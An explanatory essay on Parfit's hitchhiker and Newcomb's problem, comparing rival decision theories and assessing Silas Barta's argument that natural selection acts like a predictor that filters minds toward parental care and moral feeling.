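# Can natural selection play the predictor in Parfit's hitchhiker?

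## What are Parfit's hitchhiker and Newcomb's problem, and what does natural selection do?

Parfit's hitchhiker and Newcomb's problem are thought experiments in decision theory, the study of how a person with given aims and beliefs should choose. In both, a person receives a large benefit only if another party expects that person to accept a small loss. By the time the person chooses whether to accept the loss, the choice can no longer affect the benefit. Philosophers have argued about such cases since 1969 and still disagree about whether a rational person accepts the loss. Some writers liken natural selection to the party that hands out the benefit.

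### Parfit's traveller

Parfit's hitchhiker is named after the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that he is driving through a desert at midnight when his car breaks down. He flags down the only other driver in the desert, a stranger, and offers a great reward for a lift home. He cannot pay on the spot, so he promises to pay when they arrive.

Parfit then assumes that the traveller is transparent, meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he lies. He also assumes that the traveller is "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once the traveller is home, paying would be worse for him, because he has already had the lift. He therefore knows that he would break his promise, the stranger can tell, and the traveller spends the night in the desert. If he were someone who keeps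 promises even when this is worse for him, he would have slept at home.

Parfit argues that the traveller cannot just decide at the roadside to keep his promise, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If the traveller can decide to pay, he must believe that he will sometimes be self-denying. He is stranded because of his disposition, which is a standing tendency to act in a certain way when a certain situation arises.

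The stranger in this story is an ordinary person who would help for the reward, and needs no special powers because the traveller cannot lie. Later writers put the traveller in greater danger and made the driver better at judging him. In Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (2009), the traveller is about to die of thirst, the price is $100, and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading faces. Silas Barta's *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* (2010) replaces the human driver with Omega, a superbeing that predicts perfectly what the traveller will do, exchanges no words with him, and wants one cent. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out that Parfit's driver, unlike Omega, acts for understandable reasons.

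In all these versions, a Predictor is anything that sets a person's reward according to what that person will do, such as a shrewd motorist or an infallible alien. A Parfit-style problem is a case in which an actor receives a benefit that depends on a sacrifice the actor makes later, when it no longer brings the actor anything.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the older puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues. There are two boxes. Box A holds $1,000, and box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). Beforehand, a Predictor put the million in box B if it expected the person to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected the person to take both. The contents are already fixed when the person chooses.

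In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) asks the reader to have "enormous confidence" in a Predictor that is almost certainly right but not infallible. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) puts this confidence at 90 per cent, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put it at 99 per cent.

The case for one-boxing is that each choice is evidence about what box B contains. If the Predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, a person who takes only box B can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. A person who takes both can expect 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. With these sums, one-boxers come out ahead on average whenever the Predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent.

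The case for two-boxing is what philosophers call a dominance argument, which Yudkowsky (2010) sets out in *Timeless Decision Theory*. If box B is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only box B yields $1,000,000. If box B is empty, taking both yields $1,000 and taking only box B yields nothing. Two-boxing is $1,000 better in either case, and the choice cannot affect whether box B is full.

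In the standard problem, the person does not know what is in box B. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a version, which they credit to Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. The Predictor fills box B only if it expects the person to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. The person who sees the million before choosing has no uncertainty about what the boxes contain, and most people who consider this version think it rational to take both.

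This second version has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. Yudkowsky and Soares price the lift at $1,000 and count death in the desert as a loss of $1,000,000. The traveller who has reached the city is like the person who sees that box B is full, because each already has the million and can keep another thousand. Yet some philosophers who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing explains this, since a promise to a rescuer has moral overtones that a glass box lacks. This is plausible, although someone who thinks that promises create reasons of their own would regard the moral difference as real.

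### Four rules for choosing

The disagreement about these cases is largely about what a person should hold fixed when comparing options. Four of the rules that decision theorists have proposed recur in the dispute about natural selection.

Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects. Its followers treat the past as settled. If *q* is the probability that box B is full, one-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 to them and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is, so they take both boxes in either version. In the city they don't pay the driver, because paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. They can foresee this in the desert, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there.

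Evidential decision theory is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Its followers take one box in the standard problem, because doing so would be excellent news about what the box contains. When the boxes are transparent, they take both to get the extra $1,000, because they can already see the million and their choice gives no further news about it. They refuse to pay the driver for the same reason, so they too die in the desert. Oddly, if offered a blindfold before looking into the transparent boxes, they would pay to wear it.

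Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two pocket calculators. Neither affects the other, but if both work and both add 6288 to 1048, both display 7336. A good Predictor has something like a second calculator, a model of how the person decides. A functional decision theorist asks what would follow if her procedure led to one-boxing, and in that case the model would lead to one-boxing too. She therefore takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, even when she can see the million, and she pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker.

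The functional and evidential rules can look alike, but they lead to different choices if a lesion in the arteries makes people like smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential decision theorist, at least on the simplest reading, refrains because smoking would be bad news. A functional decision theorist smokes, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning and her chance of cancer is the same whether she imagines smoking or refraining. For Yudkowsky and Soares, then, it matters a great deal whether the thing that correlates with a choice is more like a Predictor or a lesion.

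Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned which situation it is in. The theory goes back to a forum post by Wei Dai, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), in which the chooser is a computer program that receives an input and must return an output. The program considers everywhere in the world that the same program might run on that input, or that something might predict its output, and picks the output with the best results overall. It does not first discard the possibilities that the input seems to rule out.

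Dai's example is a coin toss. An agent starts with $100. On heads, Omega asks for the $100. On tails, Omega pays $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent whose policy is to pay ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. One that refuses ends with $100 either way. An updateless agent therefore hands over the money after seeing heads, even though it knows it will get nothing in return. For the same reason, it takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem and pays the driver.

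| Rule | Newcomb, box B opaque | Newcomb, both boxes transparent | Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | takes both | takes both | refuses |
| Evidential | takes one | takes both | refuses |
| Functional | takes one | takes one | pays |
| Updateless | takes one | takes one | pays |

The last two rules agree throughout the table, but there is some disagreement about which of their features explains this. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, attribute it to the refusal to update. In their analysis, even a causal decision theorist would leave the $1,000 in a transparent box if she chose a policy without taking account of what she had seen. According to Arbital, a hitchhiker following timeless decision theory, a forerunner of the functional theory, pays without any updateless feature. Once in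 the city, it can reason that it would have died in the desert if its procedure had led it to refuse.

### The best act and the best disposition

Much of the argument about these problems is easier to follow if we separate the question of which act is best now for a person already in the city from the question of which disposition is best to have for a person who may someday need a lift.

There is wide agreement that it is better to be disposed to pay the driver and to take one box. Suppose the ride costs $1,000, the traveller's life is valued at $1,000,000, and the driver is 99 per cent accurate about honest and dishonest travellers alike. A traveller disposed to pay loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and his life in the other, for an average loss of $10,990. A traveller disposed to refuse loses his life in 99 cases out of 100, for an average loss of $990,000. Yudkowsky notes that a causal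 decision theorist would gladly make an irrevocable resolution to take one box if he could do so before the Predictor examined him, because the resolution would cause the Predictor to fill the box. Yudkowsky and Soares add that evidential decision theorists would also bind themselves if they knew about the transparent boxes in advance.

People disagree about whether the act of paying is rational. Once the traveller is in the city, paying costs $1,000 and causes nothing good for them, no matter how useful it was to be the kind of person who pays.

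Parfit thought both answers could be correct. In his example, an armed robber enters a man's house and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless he opens the safe. The robber will quite likely kill the whole family even if he does. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so threats no longer work on him and the robber can only flee. It was rational for the man to take the drug and to stay under its influence while the robber was in the house, but what he did under its influence was still irrational. Parfit called this "rational irrationality", and he used it to reject the general claim that acting on a motive cannot be irrational if it was rational to acquire the motive and would be irrational to lose it.

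He applied a similar argument to promises. Suppose that, under a theory of pure self-interest, people should make themselves believe that it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for them. If the theory is true, this belief is false, because keeping such promises is irrational under the theory. If the theory is false, its recommendation does not support the belief. So the belief's usefulness does not show that it is true.

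Yudkowsky and Soares want one answer to both questions. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had, without the trouble and expense of binding. They also find it strange that, by causal decision theory's own standards, its followers should abandon it before they next meet a Predictor. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept this consequence. In their view, the Predictor simply rewards irrational people, and a rational person is not at fault because somebody has chosen to penalise her. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the Predictor rewards a predicted act however the person arrives at it. A being that rewarded people for choosing the alphabetically first option, and only if they chose it for that reason, would be unfair in a way that Newcomb's Predictor is not.

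Parfit's robbery example shows that a good disposition can lead to a bad act. It is less clear that it settles the hitchhiker problem, because the traveller in the city, unlike the drugged man, is thinking clearly and must choose by some rule, and the dispute is about which rule that should be. The distinction between dispositions and acts matters for the comparison with nature because offspring can inherit something closer to a disposition than to a single act. A disposition may spread through a population whether or not every act it produces is rational.

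### Natural selection

Natural selection is the process by which some heritable traits become more common in a population because their bearers leave more offspring. It has three parts. The first is variation among members of the population, for example in how thick their fur is or how readily they flee. The second is inheritance, which makes offspring resemble their parents in these traits more than they resemble other members of the population. The third is a difference in reproduction, with some variants leaving more offspring than others because of the trait. When all three are present, the composition of the population tends to change from one generation to the next.

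A small difference in number of offspring is enough for a variant to spread. Suppose one animal in a hundred carries a variant for thicker fur, offspring copy their parent exactly, and carriers leave on average 1.1 offspring for every one left by non-carriers. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a tenth each generation, so carriers are in the majority after 49 generations. New variants arise through mutations, which are copying errors in the genetic material. They do not arise because the animal needs them, and most are useless or harmful. Fur thickens over many generations because thick-furred animals leave more descendants, some of which have even thicker fur.

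Biologists measure this success as fitness. The fitness of a trait in a given environment is the number of offspring its bearers can be expected to leave, usually compared with bearers of other variants. The actual number also depends on chance. Lightning may kill the fittest animal in the herd before it breeds, and in small populations such accidents can make a trait common or eliminate it regardless of its fitness, which biologists call genetic drift. Fitness also does not measure how well an animal's life goes. The traveller in the desert stands to gain his own survival and comfort, whereas fitness counts descendants, and a trait can improve an animal's life while lowering its fitness, or the reverse.

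Whether natural selection can stand in for a Predictor depends partly on what kind of thing it is. An agent, as the term is used here, is a system that chooses acts based on its own goals and its representation of the world. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) similarly defines agents as physical systems that observe the world and implement a decision algorithm. An optimisation process reliably moves things towards states that rank high on some measure, whether or not it represents that measure. A chess player looking for a winning move is both. The selection of thicker fur in a cold climate fits the definition of an optimisation process, with fitness as the measure, even if no part of the process represents fur, cold or fitness.

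## How is natural selection supposed to resemble the predictor?

Barta compares natural selection to a Predictor in *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and decision theory. He argues that evolution has put minds like ours through tests like the hitchhiker's, and that our moral feelings are a result. He makes this argument partly in the post and partly in his replies to readers, many of whom were not persuaded.

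### A filter for minds

In his version of the hitchhiker, Barta set the price absurdly low, at one cent, so that readers would feel inclined to pay. Parfit's traveller makes a promise, so if he pays, he may simply dislike breaking promises. Barta removed that motive by keeping Omega silent. His traveller promises nothing, and Omega goes only by what the traveller would do after a rescue. Barta told one reader that this was no less realistic than what natural selection can do. The reader still found it totally unrealistic, because a real driver learns what he needs to know from a spoken promise.

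He then argues that any mind that wakes up after the rescue must be one that pays. A traveller who would keep the cent, because paying after the rescue brings no further benefit, never leaves the desert. The survivors are therefore all payers, although none of them gains anything by paying. Barta calls this kind of situation a Parfitian filter.

The filter does not depend on perfect prediction. Barta told a sceptical reader that paying would still be the best policy if Omega were right 90 or even 60 per cent of the time. Suppose that half of a large group of stranded travellers would pay, and that Omega judges payers and refusers correctly 60 per cent of the time. It rescues 60 per cent of the payers and 40 per cent of the refusers, so payers make up 60 per cent of the survivors. If the test is repeated often enough, a poor judge has much the same effect as a good one. When the survivors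 are stranded repeatedly, the share of payers reaches 69 per cent after the second rescue and 98 per cent after the tenth.

Barta supposes that genes carry a way of making decisions from one generation to the next, in a compressed and slightly inaccurate form. If minds often face Parfitian filters, only the ways of making decisions that lead to payment will last.

### From the desert to the nest

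Barta's main example from nature is parental care. Parents usually make great sacrifices to look after their children, and Barta gives the ordinary evolutionary explanation, which he considers uncontroversial. Evolution largely shaped what parents want, and it eliminated parents with too little desire to care for their young. He adds that this process works as a Parfitian filter. After readers struggled to see the likeness, he wrote a note explaining which parts correspond.

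| In the desert | In evolution |
|---|---|
| Omega | natural selection |
| the traveller | the mind that genes pass down through the generations |
| the rescue | being copied into the next generation |
| paying the cent | caring for children |

Imagine a species of bird whose chicks starve unless their mother feeds them, and whose daughters inherit her tendency to feed or neglect chicks. A grown hen has already been raised, just as the traveller in the city has already had his lift. Feeding her own chicks leaves her with less food and in more danger, and it cannot affect whether she survived as a chick. But a hen with no tendency to feed chicks would almost certainly not be alive, because her mother would have let her starve.

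The word "almost" allows for mutation. An attentive mother may occasionally raise a neglectful daughter, who benefits from her mother's care but neglects her own chicks, which die. A perfect Omega would never have rescued her. Barta accepts that selection keeps uncaring minds out of the next generation with only "near-perfect" probability. He also accepts that the argument does not explain the first caring parent in a species. That parent's own parents had not cared for it, so its behaviour must come from a random change in its psychology, and only its descendants exist because of parental care.

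In this mapping, the hitchhiker is the inherited mind, which exists in many copies, rather than any single hen. This matters because what a hen received depended on what her mother did, whereas the traveller's lift depends on what he will do. The mapping works only if the disposition that mother and daughter share is enough to count them as the same traveller at different stages of the journey.

The two cases also differ in who benefits. The traveller pays Omega, who rescued him, but the hen benefits her chicks, who have done nothing for her. When a reader pointed out that the benefactor and the recipient were different, Barta replied that the parallel requires only something that does what Omega would do, not the same individual at every stage. He gave a similar answer to the objection that selection is not an agent, saying that an optimisation process would be enough.

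Barta uses selection in two different ways. Suppose our ancestors often depended on neighbours who could tell whether they would return a favour. Selection would then favour people who did, but the neighbour would be the Predictor, and selection would only have shaped the travellers. In the parental care case, there is no neighbour, and selection itself does the sorting. The claim about neighbours is more modest, and it could be true even if selection is nothing like a Predictor.

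### Acting for what one cannot cause

A filter explains why payers are common, but it does not show that they have a reason to pay. Barta's case that they do relies on chapter 7 of Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006), which argues that an act can serve a goal without causing it.

A means-end link is a relation between an act and a goal that gives someone who wants the goal a reason to act. Most such links are causal, as when a person turns a tap to get water. As Barta explains Drescher's idea, an acausal means-end link consists in what would be the case if the person acted or did not, and the choice does not cause the goal to be achieved. Barta calls the causal links "CaMELs" and the acausal ones "SAMELs", where the S stands for "subjunctive".

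Drescher (2009), in the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, introduces the idea with the example of raising his right hand. He assumes that the universe is deterministic, so that each state of it allows only one future. He then defines a property that a past state of the universe has if that state and the laws of physics together imply that his right hand is raised a billion years later. If he wants, on a whim, the universe of a billion years ago to have had this property, he only has to raise his hand. Had he kept it down, the past state would have lacked the property, even though raising his hand doesn't change or cause anything in the past. He thinks it would be a mistake to keep his hand down merely because the past is fixed.

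Drescher treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. If a person takes only the opaque box, then the earlier state of the world was one that led to this choice, and the Predictor examined that state and put the million in the box. Drescher extends the argument to transparent boxes, where he would leave the $1,000 behind even though he could see the million. He admits that this conclusion is too shocking to defend in a short talk.

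Drescher's talk moves towards ethics by using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. In his version, each player gets $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $100 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore brings a dollar more whatever the other player does. But Drescher supposes that both players can work out the correct choice, and that each knows the other can. Each can then predict the other's move by working out the correct choice, just as a person can predict what a competent friend will get when adding two numbers. If cooperating is correct, both will cooperate, and each will get $98 more than if defecting were correct.

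Drescher then drops the requirement that the two players benefit each other. When a person decides to help a stranger, her decision may mirror a third person's decision to help her, and she may already have received that help. This case resembles Barta's parents more than the hitchhiker does, since a hen also receives care from one bird and gives it to others.

Drescher's argument for cooperation, however, assumes that everyone involved is perfectly rational and knows that the others are. He said that he knew of no entirely satisfactory treatment of people with more limited rationality, and that he was offering intuitions without a formal theory. A hen and her mother are not competently solving the same problem, so any acausal link between them must rest on something else, presumably their shared inheritance.

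Even for rational people, the nature of the link is disputed. A 2009 review of *Good and Real* on the blog Bayesian Investor describes Drescher's relation as between causation and correlation. The reviewer agrees with his conclusions but cannot see why the relation should count as more than a correlation unless it is a kind of causation, and prefers to say that one-boxing causes the money to be in the box. That seems hard to accept, because the box was filled before the choice. But the complaint is fair, because some correlations give no reason to act, as the smoker with the arterial lesion shows, and Drescher needs a way to distinguish them from those that do.

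### Drescher's conjecture about evolution

Barta quotes a passage from *Good and Real* in which Drescher connects these links with evolution. Drescher observes that people can feel drawn to taking one box even if they end up taking both, just as they can feel inclined to help others even if they end up not helping. He believes that both feelings involve acausal links. People do not think of them in these terms, but noticing the relation between the act and the goal still moves them towards the act, as it would if the relation were causal.

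Drescher suspects this is no coincidence. He conjectures that natural selection favoured mental machinery that recognises means-end links and acts on them "without insisting that they be causal". It would have done so because the machinery identifies those links accurately, much as it might favour accurate eyesight.

Drescher's claim differs from Barta's, although the two are compatible. In the quoted passage, Drescher does not liken selection to a Predictor. He also attributes the machinery's success to its accuracy, whereas a Parfitian filter lets through anything advantageous, whether or not it has recognised a link correctly. Because selection favours whatever raises fitness, the conjecture must also assume that creatures good at pursuing their own goals leave more descendants, which is not always true. Drescher offers the idea as speculation and gives no biological evidence for it in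 the passage.

### How an unrewarded act comes to feel right

To connect acausal links to morality, Barta compares two choices of ice cream. Choosing a favourite flavour over the next best is not a moral matter unless eating the favourite would shorten another person's life. In the harmless case, a person can find the best choice by looking only at what it causes. In the harmful case, Barta thinks an ideal agent would also notice that if she picks her favourite despite the harm to someone else, others in her position will do the same, and already have, for the same reason. He takes from Drescher the idea that we tend to call an act "ethical" when the person implicitly takes account of acausal links, and "selfish" when she takes account only of causal ones.

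Most people have never heard of an acausal link, so Barta has to explain how they could act on one. He suggests that the tendency to do so evolved long before our ancestors could examine their own reasoning. When someone with this tendency asks herself why she should pay, she finds no future benefit, but she still feels an urge to pay and experiences it as an obligation. In the passage Barta quotes, Drescher similarly suggests that people perceive the link as others simply deserving to be treated well or, in the case of retribution, badly.

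Barta compares this with the taste of sugar. Sweetness draws us to foods that supply energy quickly, but it does not feel like gathering energy, and a person fed through a drip gets the energy without the taste. Similarly, love or gratitude could lead people to act as if they had recognised an acausal link, without feeling like that recognition. The motive makes no difference to Omega either. Barta's traveller may pay because he feels grateful or honour-bound, fears hellfire, or enjoys giving money to superbeings. Whether parents really value their children or follow an unusual decision rule is therefore a separate question.

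As evidence, he cites experiments that Joshua Greene reviewed in his dissertation on moral judgement. Researchers gave people moral dilemmas designed to exclude the harmful consequences that people usually mention. The subjects still judged the acts wrong, and some said they just knew it but could not explain why. Greene took this as a sign that people rely too much on poor intuitions. Barta replies that if some of the best acts bring no future benefit, people who are right to favour them will also be unable to name a benefit. He adds that not everyone who falls back on moral principles is acting well.

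The experiments fit Barta's account, but they do little to support it over others. People following a rule they learned as children, whose purpose they have forgotten, would give the same answers. One reader suggested that much of morality may be a by-product of traits that evolved for other reasons. Another complained that the method could justify anything. Barta had first used the hitchhiker to defend intellectual property, with authors in the role of Omega, and this reader reversed the story so that it implied people should give their work away. Barta answered that the reversed story lacked the original's crucial features. In another exchange, he said he was claiming only that moral judgements would feel alike, not that filters would lead everyone to the same ones. This makes his account easier to defend but harder to test, because it does not predict which acts people will regard as wrong.

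### Ripe fruit and shared meat

Natural selection filters all kinds of behaviour, and most of it has nothing to do with Parfit's hitchhiker. Animals that respond to the change in colour of ripening fruit eat better and leave more offspring than animals that ignore it, so the response spreads. A reader gave this example and asked whether this filter was Parfitian too.

Barta said that selection for attention to colour is not Parfitian. An animal that cares only about itself and considers only what its acts will cause has every reason to pay attention to colour, because this helps it find ripe fruit to eat. A filter is Parfitian only if an animal that reasons this way would fail it. Barta thinks that selection for parental care meets this condition, at least for the amount of care we observe. A self-interested parent that considered only the effects of its acts would not give up so much for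 its young.

The same reader described a bargain in which one person minds another's children in return for a share of the meat from a hunt. Barta pointed out that a child-minder who neglects the children can lose the meat, so causal self-interest is enough to make her do the job. The reader then reversed the roles, so that the hunter comes home after the child-minding is done and has to decide whether to share. Barta saw causal reasons here too, since a hunter who cheats may find nobody to mind his children next time. The hunter faces a Parfit-style problem only if such consequences are set aside and he would be better off keeping the meat.

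By this standard, whether a filter is Parfitian depends on what the creature wants. If a hen wants her chicks to live, feeding them is a causal means to something she wants, so parental care is no more Parfitian than eating ripe fruit. Barta's classification assumes that the parent cares only about its own welfare.

### What the argument needs

Barta's argument combines some ordinary biology with several claims about decision-making, and it needs all of the following to be true:

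- Parents differed in how much they cared for their young, offspring inherited the difference, and caring parents left more descendants. This is the least controversial part, although Barta notes that care does not raise fitness in every kind of organism.
- A process with no aims of its own can take Omega's place.
- Being copied into the next generation depends on what a mind is going to do, in the way that the traveller's rescue does. Selection responds to what earlier bearers of a disposition did, so their acts have to stand in for the present parent's choice.
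- Minds get through the filter by paying, and cannot do just as well by only appearing likely to pay.
- Caring for children is a real loss by the parent's own standards.
- The tie between a parent's care and its own existence gives it a reason to care, as a tie like the one between the two calculators might. A gene that leads both a mother and her daughter to feed their chicks looks, at first sight, more like the smoker's lesion.
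- The feeling that one ought to do something comes from filters of this kind, at least in large part, and not mainly from upbringing or as a by-product of other traits.

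## Does the predictor have to be an agent?

In most tellings, Omega looks at a traveller, comes to a conclusion about him and acts on it, as a person would. Natural selection comes to no conclusions. Barta thinks his comparison still holds, because the traveller's prospects depend on what the Predictor does, not on what kind of thing it is.

### Five steps of a rescue

The reader who had asked about ripening fruit, and whom Barta calls Robin, disagreed. In the comments on *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, Robin divided the hitchhiker's story into five steps:

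1. Omega examines the traveller.
2. Omega offers the traveller a deal.
3. The traveller accepts.
4. Omega gives the traveller a benefit.
5. The traveller gives Omega a benefit.

According to Robin, parenthood breaks this chain in two places. One party would have to make the offer, another provide the benefit, and a third receive the payment, whereas Omega does all three in the story. The examination also never takes place, because natural selection is a process that simply happens, like supply and demand. Robin contrasts this with the bargain between the hunter and the child-minder, in which the same two people go through all five steps in order and both gain.

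Barta maintained that anything that does Omega's job can be the predictor, including an optimisation process, whether or not the same party does the job throughout. He also did not accept that the parties differ, and added that Parfit himself had questioned how clear the boundaries of identity are.

Robin then objected that a hitchhiker who pays is keeping a contract, while a child has offered its parent no contract. Barta replied that he had written his version to exclude contracts, so the filter works whether or not anyone has agreed to anything.

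Several of the five steps are unnecessary. If there is no contract, the puzzle needs no offer or acceptance. In Newcomb's problem, nobody pays the Predictor, since a person who leaves the $1,000 behind does not give it to anyone. In Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), the Predictor, Omega, sets down the boxes and flies away. If Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker share a structure, that structure cannot require the Predictor to collect anything.

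Without the predictor's agency, the case still has a benefit and some tie between that benefit and a later act. In the story, the examination supplies the tie. Robin's remark that the examination is missing is therefore the serious part of the objection. But it would be just as serious if selection were an agent that rescued people without examining them, because whether something sorts travellers by what they will do is separate from whether it has aims.

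The comparison with supply and demand helps Barta. In a town with many bakers, nobody sets the price of bread, yet a baker who always sells loaves for less than the flour costs will go out of business. The market sorts bakers by their behaviour although it has no mind. *Optimisation*, a LessWrong post on how selection differs from prediction, applies the same idea to economics. Economists usually explain behaviour by incentives, but much of the same pattern would appear if people merely repeated whatever had happened to work.

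### A law that fills the boxes

Another LessWrong essay, *You're in Newcomb's Box* (2011), imagines natural selection as a possible trading partner. It anticipates the objection that nobody can trade with something that has no mind, and responds with a version of Newcomb's problem in which Omega explains that a physical law, rather than any decision of its own, determines whether the million goes into the box. The essay then asks whether the reader would refuse to negotiate with physical laws.

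Replacing the agent with a predictor that isn't one gives neither side in the dispute over Newcomb's problem a reason to switch, because the choice is still evidence of what is in the box, and the contents are still fixed before the choice is made.

In the comments, the author suggests two further replacements. One is an evolutionary process trained on copies of every human mind that has ever existed, in chronological order, which acts like a predictor but has no awareness of being one. The other is an Omega that finds the past player most like the present one, instead of making a prediction, and fills box B only if that player took one box. The author thinks neither change should alter the answer, provided the difference in payouts is large enough to make up for a weaker link between the player's choice and the contents of box B.

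A commenter worked through a similar case with a predictor called Psi, which is right 95 per cent of the time. One-boxing is then worth 0.95 × $1,000,000, or $950,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.95 × $1,000 plus 0.05 × $1,001,000, or $51,000 (the comment gives $50,950 because it omits the extra $1,000 when box B is full). If Psi instead looks up what Omega predicted for the most similar person, and that person's choice matches the player's 95 per cent of the time, the probabilities and therefore the expected payoffs stay the same.

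These sums use the chance of a full box given each choice, which is the chance an evidential decision theorist considers. A functional decision theorist also asks why the choice and the contents match. If the past player reasoned in the same way as the present one, the match resembles the one between the two pocket calculators. If they only shared a hair colour that correlates with one-boxing, it looks more like the smoker's lesion. Requiring the match to come from shared reasoning still doesn't require the predictor to be an agent, since a pocket calculator has no goals.

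The physical-law reply assumes a good deal, since no known law makes the contents of a box depend on what somebody will choose later. Such a law could replace Omega, but the contents would still have to depend on something already present that indicates the choice, such as the state of the person's brain. Someone who thinks natural selection has no such link to future conduct can therefore accept the reply and still reject the analogy.

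Barta later defined Newcomblike problems without a Predictor. *against newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) quotes the definition from a 2011 post. In a Newcomblike problem, a person would be in a position to enjoy a larger benefit only if they would harm themselves in certain outcomes. Barta adds that the benefit may be a mere probability, and that many such relationships exist because people's decisions are correlated. thiagovscoelho regards this as a pretence that anything in the world resembles Newcomb's problem, and he calls the problem's idealisation "actively reality-denying".

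Leaving out the Predictor makes the definition very broad. Taken alone, it seems to cover buying bread, since a customer would not get the loaf unless she would pay for it. But the customer's payment causes her to get the loaf, while the hitchhiker's payment comes too late to cause his rescue. It is more important for the definition to require that the payment come too late to cause the benefit than to require that the predictor be an agent.

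### What the payoffs depend on

A simple calculation shows what a traveller needs to know about a Predictor. Let *a* be the probability of rescue for a traveller who would pay, and *b* the probability for one who would refuse. Life is worth *V*, the price is *c*, and death counts as zero. A payer can expect *a*(*V* − *c*) and a refuser can expect *bV*, so payers do better when

*a*(*V* − *c*) > *bV*.

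Suppose *V* is $1,000,000, *c* is $1,000, and the Predictor rescues 60 per cent of payers and 40 per cent of refusers. A payer's expected payoff is 0.6 × $999,000, or $599,400, and a refuser's is $400,000. Rearranging the inequality shows that payers do better whenever *c* is less than *V*(1 − *b*/*a*), which is about $333,333 here.

| Chance of rescue for a payer | Chance of rescue for a refuser | Payer expects | Refuser expects |
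|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $999,000 | $0 |
| 60% | 40% | $599,400 | $400,000 |
| 40.1% | 40% | $400,599 | $400,000 |
| 40% | 40% | $399,600 | $400,000 |

With so much at stake, a chance of rescue just a tenth of a percentage point higher is enough to make up for the $1,000 payment. If payers and refusers have the same chance, refusers do better, because payers give up the $1,000 and gain nothing by being disposed to pay.

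No term in the inequality stands for a motive. The 60 and 40 per cent figures could describe a motorist who is slightly good at reading faces, a machine with a faulty sensor, or a law of nature.

The calculation works for hens too, if we count offspring instead of dollars. Suppose a neglectful hen lays ten eggs and an attentive one lays six, because feeding chicks takes time and food. Half of all fed chicks grow up, but only one unfed chick in fifty does. An attentive hen then leaves 0.5 × 6 = 3 grown offspring, and a neglectful hen leaves 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. If daughters always take after their mothers, attentive hens take over the population, even though no agent has judged them.

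These hens would take over just as quickly if a farmer arranged the same survival rates on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* compares selection in nature to the work of breeders, who choose which animals reproduce. In nature, limited food and nesting sites have a similar effect because they stop populations from growing indefinitely. Unlike nature, a breeder has a result in mind, but the hens' descendants depend only on which birds breed.

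The comparison so far concerns which disposition does better. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who has criticised functional decision theory, holds that it is rational to take both boxes when they are transparent, even though almost everyone who takes only one gets a million. He could accept every line of the table and still think it irrational to pay. The inequality supports Barta's claim that a process can do Omega's sorting, but it cannot show that the survivors have a reason to pay.

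### Optimisers without a mind

In replying to Robin, Barta assumes there is a useful difference between an agent and an optimisation process. Several writers have tried to define that difference, and their definitions do not all agree.

In *An Alien God* (2007), Yudkowsky warns against imagining a purposeful being and calling it evolution. No "Evolution Fairy", as he calls it, surveys nature, decides what would be a good idea and promotes the right genes. Genes for a better rattle spread among rattlesnakes because the rattle leads to more copies of those genes, perhaps by making predators wary.

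Yudkowsky argues that if living things had a single designer, its work would be very strange. Foxes seem well designed for catching rabbits, and rabbits for escaping foxes, but nobody designs a toaster with one part that brings electricity to the coils and another that keeps it away. He concludes that there are as many evolutions as there are breeding populations. He doesn't attribute the results to chance, though, because selection is not random even though mutation is.

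Yudkowsky adds in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) that selection works only through actual consequences, whereas a human brain can imagine consequences before they happen. On this view, selection lacks a representation of the outcomes. *Optimisation* similarly distinguishes entities that act on predictions about how to reach an outcome from entities whose behaviour exists because it led to that outcome in the past. A hacker breaking into a secure system is an example of prediction, and bacteria developing resistance to an antibiotic are an example of selection.

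The distinction matters in practice because an entity guided by predictions can look for another way to reach its goal when circumstances change, while selected behaviour often goes wrong in unfamiliar surroundings. For example, people still have drives that used to lead to many descendants, but they now use contraceptives. The post also warns that anyone who mistakes selection for prediction will see intentions where there are none.

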